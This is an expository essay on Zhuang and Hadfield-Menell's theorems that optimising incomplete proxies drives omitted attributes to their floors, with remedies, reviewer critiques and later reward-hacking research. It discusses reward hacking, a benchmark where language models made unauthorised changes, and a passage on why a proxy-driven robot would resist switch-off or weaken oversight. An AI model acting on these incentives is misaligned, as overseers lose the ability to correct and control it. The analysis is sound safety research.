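The principal can't have unlimited amounts of everything. A state is feasible only if $C(s) \leq 0$, where $C$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up some of a shared resource and lowering it frees some. Each attribute has a floor $b_i$, the lowest value it can take.

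The principal can change the world only through a robot, and she can't list everything she cares about. She gives the robot a proxy that depends on $J$ of the attributes, with $J$ smaller than $L$. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it mentions. It may even weigh those attributes exactly as she would, so that its only fault is what it leaves out. (A proxy that mentions everything but weighs it wrongly can also fail, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, later proved.)

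The robot starts from an initial state $s^{(0)}$ and changes the world gradually:

$$s^{(t)} = s^{(0)} + \int_0^t f(u)\,du$$

Here $f(u)$ is the direction and speed of change at time $u$, and every state along the way must be feasible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot eventually brings the proxy arbitrarily close to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value. They assume nothing else about how the robot works. Their results therefore apply to any method that achieves this, but don't show how long it takes.

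### Where the unmentioned attributes end up

By Theorem 1, if the state converges to some final state $s^*$ as the robot optimizes the proxy, then every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum value, $s^*_k = b_k$.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has maximized the proxy, but some attribute the proxy omits is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the resource, which the robot could use to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and score higher on the proxy, so the robot could not have maximized it.

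The robot takes resources from the forest because it can use them elsewhere, and it stops only when none are left. The argument doesn't depend on the robot disliking forests.

The proof also doesn't depend on the principal's preferences. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that Theorem 1 requires only the proxy to be increasing. Because the theorem holds for any true utility, it can't establish that the principal is harmed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the attributes the proxy omits to their minimum values may not be a mistake. If the principal cares very little about the forest and a great deal about coffee, the state with the forest at its minimum could be the best one available.

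### An example where utility rises and then collapses

Whether the principal loses depends on how the value of each attribute changes as the robot moves resources around. Suppose she cares about two attributes, $a$ and $b$, whose sum may not exceed 0, and her utility is

$$U = (1 - e^{-a}) + (1 - e^{-b})$$

Each attribute contributes at most 1, but its contribution falls faster and faster as the attribute becomes more negative. The proxy is $a$ alone. The robot starts at $(-1, 1)$ and raises $a$ by taking from $b$.

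Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

This is how much true utility changes per unit of resource moved into that attribute. In the example, the sensitivities are $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$.

| State $(a, b)$ | Proxy | True utility | Sensitivity of $a$ | Sensitivity of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
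| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1.09 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1.09 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| (2, −2) | 2 | −5.52 | 0.14 | 7.39 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | −18.1 | 0.05 | 20.1 |

At first, a unit of resource is worth about seven times as much to the principal in $a$ as in $b$, so moving resource from $b$ to $a$ benefits her and raises the proxy. At $(0, 0)$, the best feasible state, a unit is worth the same in both. The robot keeps moving resource past that point, although the principal now loses more than she gains. By $(3, -3)$, moving a little more loses her about 400 times as much as it gains. The proxy rises by 1 in every row of the table, so a principal who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

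### The condition for loss

Theorem 2 identifies the general property behind this pattern. It concerns the set of states that are feasible and give the principal utility of at least $u$:

$$\{s : C(s) \leq 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \geq u\}$$

The condition requires this set to be compact for every $u$, meaning that it includes its boundary and fits inside a finite box. Moving far enough in any direction must therefore make the world either infeasible or worse than $u$. The definition leaves out the floors because they would usually bound the set on their own.

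Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if the following is true: for every level of utility $u$, every incomplete proxy and every attribute $k$ that the proxy omits, there is a number $B$ such that if the floor $b_k$ is below $B$, optimizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or lower.

The example meets the condition. Utility of at least −18 requires $e^{-a} + e^{-b}$ to be no more than 20, so neither attribute can be below about −3. Since their sum can't exceed 0, neither can be above about 3. All states with at least this much utility therefore fit inside a small square, and the same argument works for any other utility level.

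The same numbers illustrate the proof that compactness leads to loss. Among feasible states with utility of at least −18, the highest value of $a$ is about 2.99. This maximum exists because the set is compact. If the floor of $b$ is lower than −2.99, the robot can take a little more from $b$ and push $a$ higher. Every feasible state with a higher $a$ has utility below −18, and the robot must end up in one of those states because it raises $a$ as far as it can. The general proof replaces −18 with any $u$ and $a$ with any incomplete proxy. The trade from Theorem 1 then raises the proxy above the highest score compatible with utility of at least $u$.

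The proof in the other direction starts from a set that isn't compact. Some attribute can then go to positive or negative infinity along a route where utility never drops below some $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a path that keeps returning to this route and a proxy that rewards following the route. Along that path, the proxy rises as far as it can, and the principal keeps getting utility of at least $u$.

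A simple case is $U = 2a + b$, with the same limit on the sum and $a$ as the proxy again. From $(0, 0)$ the robot moves to $(1, -1)$, $(2, -2)$ and so on, and utility rises from 0 to 1 to 2. It keeps rising as long as the robot continues, because a unit of resource is always worth 2 in $a$ and 1 in $b$. A lower floor now helps the principal. If $b$ can fall only to −3, she ends with 3, and if it can fall to −100, she ends with 100.

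With the same preferences, a different proxy could still make her worse off. If she had mentioned $b$ instead of $a$, the robot would have moved to $(-1, 1)$ and then $(-2, 2)$, and her utility would have fallen to −1 and then −2. When the compactness condition fails, the theorem guarantees only that at least one proxy doesn't cause the loss.

### How low is low enough?

By Theorem 2, for any level of loss, there is a floor low enough to produce it. It doesn't follow that the floors in the real world produce a large loss, or any loss at all.

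In the first example, the principal ends at −18.1 if the floor for $b$ is −3, and at −100 if it is about −4.6. If the floor is −1, the robot stops at $(1, -1)$ and leaves her exactly where she started. With a floor of −0.5, she ends at −0.26, well above her starting point of −1.09, even though the robot has lowered $b$ as far as it could.

Neth makes this point with a different constraint, $2^x + 2^y \leq 20$. Both variables have a floor of 0, true utility is $x + y$, and the proxy is $x$. The compactness condition holds. The robot ends with $y$ at 0 and $x$ at about 4.25, so the utility of a principal who started at $(3, 3)$ falls from 6 to about 4.25, while that of a principal who started at $(2, 2)$ rises from 4 to about 4.25. If the floor of $y$ were −3, the second principal would also end up worse off, because $x$ could rise only to about 4.31 and utility would be about 1.31.

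Any fixed set of floors also limits how bad things can get. Utility increases with every attribute, so no state can be worse than the one with every attribute at its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which is true if an unmentioned attribute has no floor, but not otherwise. The paper's original supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), described compactness as the key criterion, even though the theorem already included the floor. In the published paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a low enough floor as a second criterion.

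The mathematics can't establish how far an attribute can fall or how much people would mind, because these are facts about the world. For example, a video site's content diversity is lowest when everyone sees the same clip, which would be tedious but perhaps tolerable if the clip were good. The well-being of the site's users could fall much further.

Neth also objects that the condition is too strong in ruling out every utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never drop below some value, all feasible states are at least that good, and the feasible states extend downwards without end. In the first example, suppose the principal rescales her utility to $1/(1 + e^{-U})$, which lies between 0 and 1. She ranks every state exactly as before. On the way from $(-1, 1)$ to $(3, -3)$, her utility rises from 0.25 to 0.5, falls back to 0.25 and then drops almost to 0. She has as much reason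 as before to stop the robot at $(0, 0)$, but the compactness condition no longer holds. The condition therefore depends on how she measures her losses, and proxies can do harm even when it fails. Neth proposes other conditions that don't have this problem.

### Diminishing returns

Compactness is hard to recognize in practice, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more familiar set of conditions that guarantees it. Proposition 1 requires three things:

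- the sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute rises, and tends to 0;
- $U$ and $C$ are additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of functions of one attribute at a time;
- each extra unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed amount $\eta > 0$ of the resource.

Sensitivity can fall because each additional unit of something is worth less, as with a fifth cup of coffee, or because each is harder to get, as with the last few seconds off a delivery time. Either reason is enough on its own. Separability is a stronger requirement than it looks, because it excludes a principal who values left shoes only when she has matching right shoes.

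We can see why these conditions are sufficient by considering what happens if the world moves in a straight line for ever. Some attributes have to fall, since otherwise the robot would run out of resource. Utility becomes less and less sensitive to the attributes that rise, while its sensitivity to those that fall increases or stays the same. Eventually every unit of resource the robot moves loses more utility than it gains, by at least a fixed margin, so utility drops below any level. The first example meets all three conditions, but the second, $U = 2a + b$, does not, because its sensitivities stay at 2 and 1.

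The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In Neth's example, the marginal cost of $x$ is close to zero when $x$ is very negative, so there is no fixed minimum $\eta$, but the compactness condition still holds.

### Content recommendation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes. Users have limited attention and the interface has limited space, so the sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100.

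Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers therefore reward revenue and engagement quality. In the paper, the site starts with a chronological or random ranking, which gives it high diversity and well-being. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

Specific numbers make the timing clearer. Suppose all four floors are 0, the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, and the site starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, with the attributes in the order above. If the system raises the first two together and lowers the last two together, the site passes through these states:

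| State | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The principal is no worse off than at the start until the proxy reaches 99% of its maximum. She loses almost 2 points over the last 1%, because diversity and well-being have become scarce and the system gains very little by giving up more of them.

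The result also depends on where the site starts. At $(3, 3, 3, 3)$ the true utility is 12 and the site is using only 36 of its 100 units of resource. The system can raise revenue and engagement quality to 6.4 each without reducing diversity or well-being, which brings the total to 18.8. It then cuts diversity and well-being to zero, and the total falls to 14.1. The principal loses most of what she gained but is still better off than when she started.

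Adding attributes to the proxy improves the outcome even if the proxy remains incomplete. With revenue alone, the site ends at a total of 10. With any two attributes it ends at 14.1, with any three at 17.3, and with all four at 20. A principal who starts at 16 therefore gains from a proxy that omits only one attribute.

This case only partly meets the conditions of Theorem 2, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting them. Squares fit the model's assumptions only for values of 0 and above, where more of an attribute uses more of the resource. Lowering diversity from 0 to −5 would use as much attention as raising it to 5, so the system would leave it at 0 however low it was allowed to go. True utility still peaks and then declines, but the loss can't grow without limit as it does in the example with exponentials.

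### The reviewers' doubts

The four NeurIPS reviewers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper mostly accepted the proofs but questioned their value. One reviewer restated the results in plain prose, which made Theorem 2 look close to a tautology, since it said that going arbitrarily far must do arbitrary harm unless there is some way of going arbitrarily far without doing such harm. This reviewer thought that the results depended heavily on the assumption that everything increases in every attribute, and that the setting seemed more general than it was and was too restricted to apply to any real reinforcement learning problem.

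The criticism is fair about the proofs, which are short, but it slightly understates the result. Theorem 2 shows that if the compactness condition holds and the floor is low enough, neither a well-chosen proxy nor a gentler optimization method avoids the loss. Someone might expect either to work before seeing the proof.

The same reviewer suggested using linear utility and a convex constraint, with pictures, and wondered whether the general results were equivalent to the linear case. They are for problems that meet the conditions of Proposition 1. In the exponential example, let $p = 1 - e^{-a}$ and $q = 1 - e^{-b}$, so that each attribute is measured by the utility it contributes. True utility is then $p + q$, and the limit on the sum becomes $(1-p)(1-q) \geq 1$, which is a convex region. The only change is that diminishing returns now appear in the constraint, where each further unit of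 utility from an attribute uses more of the limited sum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed to simplify the presentation, and the reviewer raised the score to 7. The published theorems still use general functions, but the content-recommendation example has linear utility.

Another reviewer asked how the model related to established models of human choice and to reinforcement learning, and thought it obvious that someone could construct cases where a partial objective does great harm. A third welcomed a formal version of an informal claim by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a system optimizing a few of many variables will often push the others to extreme values. This reviewer's main complaints were about the remedies the paper proposes.

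The fourth reviewer disagreed with the whole setup, arguing that it assumed an AI system that could perform arbitrary tasks, whereas engineers build systems for specific tasks and test each objective before relying on it. General-purpose systems are much less hypothetical now than they were in 2020. Even then, the objection was weaker than it looked, because a recommender system can reduce the diversity of what people see without general intelligence, as long as it influences something its objective omits. The reviewer also questioned whether a fixed list of numbers combined into a single score can represent human preferences, and that doubt still applies.

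The meta-reviewer grouped the concerns about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper under real-world applicability, transparency and philosophy. The meta-reviewer judged that the authors could fix the lack of transparency, and that the value of turning an accepted informal idea into a formal result outweighed the other concerns.

### What the model leaves out

The constraint puts every pair of attributes in conflict, since lowering one always frees resources for another. But many things that people value support each other. Suppose a site's revenue can't exceed twice its diversity, because bored users leave, and the two together can't exceed 9. A system that maximizes revenue then chooses 6 for revenue and 3 for diversity, so diversity stays well above 0 even though the objective omits it. Theorem 1 doesn't apply, because reducing diversity would also reduce revenue. A more capable system might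 find a way to keep bored users on the site, and the conflict would return.

The proxy in the model is also fixed and written in advance. A robot that learns its reward may do better or worse. In simulations for his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell studied a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken, and may overrule her. When the robot's model of her preferences included irrelevant features, it learned more slowly but had made up the loss after 100 rounds. When the model lacked features that mattered, the robot kept overruling correct orders, and she would have been better off with one that always obeyed. In the coffee version, she sometimes orders a low-calorie drink to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot's model doesn't include the budget, so it treats these orders as mistakes and starts making her high-calorie drinks every time. More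 orders of the same kind don't help, because the robot has no way to represent the budget.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not include uncertainty. The robot treats the proxy as the principal's complete objective, which inverse reward design and the off-switch game are designed to prevent. The principal's true utility is a fixed function, and she is never mistaken about it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left uncertain preferences, limits on human rationality and the combination of several people's preferences to future work.

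With several principals, the attributes might represent different people's well-being. Neth notes that using a single $U$ then assumes someone has already worked out how to compare one person's gain with another's. By Theorem 1, optimizing a proxy that counts only some of these people drives everyone else's well-being to its floor.

Finally, the model assumes that the robot never stops optimizing. Real systems run out of time, data or ability, and they may stop while the principal is still gaining. On the recommendation site, a system that stalled with the proxy at 10 could leave her with the best possible outcome, and one that stalled at 14 would leave her no worse off than before. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) later argued in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for limiting capabilities by the right amount for this reason. The designer would still need a way to identify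 that limit, because the proxy rises both before and after it.

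## Remedies in the same model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the proxy incomplete and change either which attributes the robot may alter or how long it works with the same proxy, instead of looking for the right moment to stop it. They still assume the compactness condition, so a fixed proxy would end in loss if the floors were low enough. They also assume $U$ and $C$ are smooth, $U$ is concave, and $C$ is convex (roughly, as attributes rise, marginal returns never increase and marginal costs never fall).

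### Leaving everything else alone

In the first remedy, the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The principal gives it the proxy

$$\tilde{U}(s_{\mathcal{J}}) = U(s_{\mathcal{J}},\, s_{\mathcal{K}}^{(0)})$$

which is her true utility with the unmentioned attributes $s_{\mathcal{K}}$ fixed where they started. By Proposition 2, the proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. One reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper called this more a definition than a theorem. That seems right, and the hard part is building a robot that obeys the restriction.

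On the recommendation site, where the squares of the four attributes may sum to at most 100, the system that pursued revenue and engagement quality from $(3, 3, 3, 3)$ now stops at $(6.4, 6.4, 3, 3)$, so true utility ends at 18.8 instead of 14.1. But from $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ the restricted system can't improve on its starting point, because diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units of resource and must stay fixed. It therefore can't reach the best state, $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, where true utility is 4 points higher.

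The proxy also has to weight its own attributes correctly. If the designers gave 100 points for revenue and 1 for engagement quality, the system would lower the site's total from 18.8, at $(6.4, 6.4, 3, 3)$, to about 15.1 without changing diversity or well-being.

Another reviewer objected that holding things constant is often undesirable even when it is possible. If a tree is growing nearby and the proxy doesn't mention its height, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back. The remedy therefore suits only a world where the robot causes all change. This reviewer didn't think the authors' reply addressed the objection.

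Work on side effects usually avoids the tree problem by changing the baseline. Like earlier work, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with what would happen if the agent did nothing at that step. The tree grows if the robot does nothing, so letting it grow is not penalized, while cutting it counts as a change. Restarting the comparison at every step also keeps the robot from being penalized repeatedly for the same broken vase. The method penalizes only changes for the worse, which it estimates by averaging over several imagined sets of values. However, once a robot has turned on a tap, letting the sink overflow counts as doing nothing, so the penalty has to anticipate the flood when the tap opens.

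In office software, listing what an agent may change is easier than listing everything it should leave alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user has authorized. A program replays the agent's actions and flags any successful change outside the list. Eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs.

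Much of that came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when she has sent two with the same subject. The model should have asked which one, but it acted without asking in 38.8% of the runs with ambiguous requests. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorized change. A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the goal about 88% of the time, but made unauthorized changes in 7.5% and 23.9% of runs, respectively.

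In a smaller test with three models, a policy of confirming before acting cut unauthorized changes by 52–71% but also lowered task success by 13–17 percentage points. The benchmark counts unauthorized changes whether or not they cause harm, and some users would welcome a few of them, such as a note added to the internal ticket linked to a customer's complaint.

### Changing the proxy along the way

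The second remedy lets the principal intervene at regular intervals. Each time, she sees the state's full history and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

On its own, this guarantees her nothing. Between two interventions, a robot could wreck diversity and still increase the proxy by raising revenue very slightly. In the proof of Proposition 3, the robot raises one proxy attribute at a rate of $\varepsilon$ and lowers an unmentioned one at a rate of $1/\varepsilon$. Because $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, no interval is short enough to be safe. The best outcome she can guarantee is no change, which she gets by switching the robot off immediately.

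Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient. A state is efficiently reachable if no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing at least one attribute less and none more. Suppose the site is at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ and the system raises revenue to 2. This takes 3 units of resource, which the system can free by lowering diversity to 6.78. Lowering diversity to 6 would free 13 units and leave 10 unused, so an efficient system wouldn't do that, though it can still lower diversity to increase something the proxy rewards.

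With an efficient robot, the principal can get a guarantee by building the proxy from the $J$ attributes with the strictly largest sensitivities and fixing everything else in it at its present value, as before. Theorem 3 shows that, near the current state, any efficient move that raises this proxy also raises true utility.

The sensitivity of each attribute on the site is $1/(2s_i)$, so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for the other two. The sensitivities change as the system moves, which introduces an error. That error grows with the square of the distance, while the gain in utility grows in proportion to the distance, so the gain exceeds the error over short distances. One reviewer compared this to a small step of gradient descent that uses only the largest components.

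The principal can then recalculate the sensitivities, write a new proxy and repeat. If the robot's speed is below $\varepsilon$ and the time between updates is $\delta$, it can't move further than $\varepsilon\delta$ before she intervenes. By Proposition 4, utility keeps rising as long as that distance stays inside the neighbourhood where Theorem 3 holds. Hadfield-Menell said in a 2021 interview on Imbue's podcast (*Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*) that a proxy used this way may not define what someone wants in the long run, but can supply "local directions of improvement".

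How often the principal has to update depends on the current state. Suppose the system raises the first two attributes together and lowers the last two together. From $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, it can move 12 units away before her utility falls back to its starting level. From $(4.9, 4.9, 5.1, 5.1)$, it can move only about 0.4 units away, though a small overshoot does little harm there, since continuing to $(6, 6, 3.7, 3.7)$ lowers her utility by only half a point. She could also have the system move the resources back, because every change in the model is reversible. The frequency of updates still matters, because she would have to live with the worse state in the meantime.

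A reviewer complained that the submitted paper claimed to show that interaction is necessary in one case, when the results show only that it is sufficient. The published abstract calls some interaction "desirable".

### When the most sensitive attributes are tied

The guarantee of improvement no longer holds when the $J+1$ most sensitive attributes all have the same sensitivity. Suppose the site is at $(3, 3, 3, 8.54)$, with plenty of community well-being, little of anything else, and a true utility of 17.54. The first three sensitivities are all 0.167 and the fourth is 0.059, so a proxy with two attributes has to omit one of the three most sensitive.

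Suppose the designers choose revenue and engagement quality for the proxy, and the system raises each to 3.1. True utility rises to 17.67 if the system takes the resource from well-being, but falls to 17.53 if it takes the resource from diversity. Both moves are efficient, so Theorem 3 does not help here, though a proxy with three attributes would have worked.

Interactive updates can also lead to a tie like this. Starting from $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, a system that takes everything it needs from diversity eventually reaches $(4.12, 4.12, 4.12, 7)$. True utility is then 19.4, and the designers can't write a two-attribute proxy that is sure to improve it.

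Combining the two remedies solves this. The robot holds unmentioned attributes constant, and at each update the principal names the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one. She has to include the least sensitive because the robot can no longer take resources from anything the proxy omits. If each round lasts until the system has done all it can, three rounds are enough:

| Round | Attributes in the proxy | State afterwards | True utility |
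|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (3, 3, 3, 8.54) | 17.54 |
| 1 | Revenue, well-being | (6.40, 3, 3, 6.40) | 18.81 |
| 2 | Revenue, engagement quality | (5, 5, 3, 6.40) | 19.40 |
| 3 | Diversity, well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

By Proposition 5, this procedure always converges to a best feasible state. Utility never falls from one round to the next and can't exceed its maximum, so it levels off. It can't level off while two sensitivities differ, because a trade between those attributes would still raise it. Once all the sensitivities are equal and no resource is left over, concavity and convexity ensure that no other feasible state is better. Without those assumptions, equal sensitivities could mark the worst division. For example, if utility is $a^2 + b^2$ and there are ten units to share, utility is equally sensitive to both attributes at $(5, 5)$, where it is 50, but it reaches 100 at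 $(10, 0)$.

The result is surprisingly strong because the proxy never includes more than two attributes, however many the principal cares about. The earlier remedies guarantee only that she ends up better off than she started. This one requires the demanding assumptions of both, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each is hard to put into practice.

### Knowing and seeing what matters

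The reviewer who raised the growing tree example also pointed out that finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing $U$. A principal who knew $U$ could give it to the robot. She would also need to know $C$, which is hard to learn in a complex environment.

The objection is strong, but it overstates what she needs. She only has to judge where a small increase in resources would do the most good now, which doesn't require a formula for everything she values. An editor can see that a site has become monotonous without being able to say how much monotony matters at every level of revenue.

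The guarantee fails if an attribute the principal omitted is more sensitive than one she included, so her judgement has to cover attributes nobody has thought of. If the designers at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ chose diversity and well-being by mistake and never corrected the choice, the system would reduce revenue and engagement quality to zero, and true utility would fall from 16 to 14.1. The remedies therefore do much less for a principal who has forgotten something than for one who knows what she wants but can put only part of it into a proxy.

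Some recent methods have the robot find the gaps. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that, like the one Merker and colleagues built, works out which features its teacher covered poorly and asks about them. This should help with features the robot can already represent, but it probably won't reveal a feature that the robot's model lacks and the teacher hasn't thought of.

Repeated interaction gives the principal another chance to notice an attribute she forgot at the start, which may become obvious as it gets scarcer. She has to be able to observe it, though, and in the model she sees the whole state at every update. On the recommendation site, however, well-being is the attribute she is most likely to leave out of the proxy because it is hard to measure, and for the same reason she is likely to notice its decline late.

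### Keeping up with the system

Proposition 4 also requires the system to change slowly compared with the people supervising it. A system that retrains fully after each update may not meet this condition. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the performance of several methods they compared with their own fluctuated or got worse as more answers were collected, because a small change in the reward could greatly change the resulting behaviour. Someone using such a method would need to know the true reward to tell a good round from a bad one. Their own method was much steadier in three of the four benchmarks.

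Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated updating on a small language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward learned from people's choices between outputs. The researchers ran four rounds of RLHF, each time collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions, learning a new reward from those comparisons and training against it. A much larger reward model made the comparisons in place of people, so the researchers could measure the "true" reward directly.

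Updating the reward helped a great deal. With one round, the true reward fell below zero once training had taken the model far from where it began, but with four rounds it stayed positive. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Learning each new reward from the comparisons of every round so far, not just the latest, worked best.

Wolf and colleagues got their best results by returning to the original model at the start of each round. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model continues from the state the last proxy led to. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover. They attribute this to a loss of variety in its outputs, which left later rounds little to learn from. On the recommendation site, the designers can always move resources back from revenue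 to diversity. Changes to a trained model may not be reversible in this way, so a late update can do more harm than the theory suggests. The models were very small by current standards, though, and no people took part in the experiments.

The remedies also depend on the robot accepting each update, which it does by definition in the model. Suppose the site has reached $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ and the designers want to switch the robot off. The proxy is at 10 and could still reach 14.1, so stopping scores worse on the proxy than continuing. This robot also lacks the uncertainty that gives the robot in the off-switch game a reason to defer.

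Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that designers need to ensure that the robot doesn't hinder updates, but they don't say how. Making the robot efficient won't ensure this. If the proxy also omits the principal's ability to intervene, and weakening that ability frees resources the robot can use, an efficient robot has the same reason to weaken it as it had to reduce diversity. More frequent updates would at least give the robot less time to do so before the principal noticed.

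## How the result fares in later theory and in language models

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 predicts a loss because attributes compete for a limited resource, and the robot takes that resource from the attributes the proxy omits. A proxy can also fail without competition, for example by giving a high score to something its designer never examined. Adding the scarcest attributes to the proxy helps when attributes compete, but does little when the proxy misjudges unfamiliar things. The remedy therefore depends on which problem causes the failures that researchers observe.

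In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined a proxy as hackable if some change in behaviour would raise it while lowering the true reward. Almost every proxy is hackable by this definition. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, trivial cases aside, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a narrower definition of reward hacking. It requires the kind of correlation that Liu and colleagues assume between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than that policy achieves. On the recommendation site, optimizing revenue and engagement quality raised true utility from 12 to 14.1 from one starting point and lowered it from 16 to 14.1 from another. The proxy is hackable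 in both cases, but only the fall from 16 could count as hacking under the narrower definition.

### The same trade-off with a fixed budget of effort

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* stays close to the original mechanism. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the principal's real priorities.

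Suppose there are 10 units of effort and two equally important qualities, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation measures only one of them. If the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the principal's priorities, it treats the unmeasured quality as half as important as the measured one. It then spends 8 units on the measured quality and 2 on the unmeasured one, for a total value of 4.24, compared with 4.47 for an even split. If the agent follows only the evaluation, it spends nothing on the unmeasured quality and the total is 3.16.

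The paper's main proposition is that the principal gets less than the best possible result. This is weaker than Theorem 2, under which she can end up worse off than when she started. The paper also calls the distortion inevitable because any evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work it judges, but a single number could score every quality at its proper weight, and an agent that maximized it would divide its effort correctly. The proof needs the evaluation to give some quality no weight, which again makes it an incomplete proxy.

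Another argument is that agents with many tools are harder to check fully, because the interactions between tools also need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If each tool and each pair adds one quality to check, and developers can make five checks per tool, they cover 50 of 55 qualities with ten tools but only 500 of 5,050 with 100.

### Objectives that score only outcomes

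Marklund and colleagues place the 2020 result among scenarios where reward hacking might be catastrophic, but say it is unclear whether those scenarios are easy to avoid. Their own model has a set of possible outcomes, each with a true reward between −1 and 1, and an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. It has no list of attributes and no shared resource. Because the true reward has a lower limit, the model covers cases that Theorem 2's compactness condition excludes.

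They study objectives they call consequentialist, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent achieves them. A reward for curing cancer is consequentialist, while a reward for imitating a doctor's actions is not. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can ask for a cure without knowing how to find one, but they leave the agent free to use any method.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, which reflects no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The second is a highly capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward. In this model, the agent's competence makes a wrong objective dangerous, because it could rearrange the world into something nobody wants.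 A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two baselines.

Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that a proxy must carry to keep the agent above the threshold. They illustrate it with a simple case, in which each outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0). The bound, in bits, is then

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{p_{\text{safe}}} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-p_{\text{safe}}}\right]$$

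Here $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the share of outcomes that are safe, $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that the agent can bring about a given outcome, and $V$ is the average true reward the designer requires. If both probabilities are one in a million and she wants a safe result at least half the time, the bracket comes to about 9 bits, so the proxy needs at least 9 million bits. Comparing a pair of outcomes supplies at most one bit, so she would have to make at least 9 million comparisons. In the same world, an uninformed policy could be safe 90% of the time.

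The factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ appears because the designer writes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. If the agent can't bring about the top outcome in the designer's ranking, it tries the next, and it goes through about a million entries before finding one it can reach. Many of those entries have to be safe. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome could take terabytes and a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

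The result depends heavily on an assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences are far more regular. Someone who dislikes broken vases dislikes them in billions of possible outcomes, and can convey this in one sentence. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which the outcomes within each known group share a value. They argue that the bound stays large if the agent can reach either everything in a group or nothing in it. But a group as broad as "the power stays on" contains outcomes that a capable agent can almost always reach, and the multiplier then drops to nearly 1. The theorem is therefore a strong argument that arbitrary preferences would take too long to specify, but a less convincing one that human preferences would.

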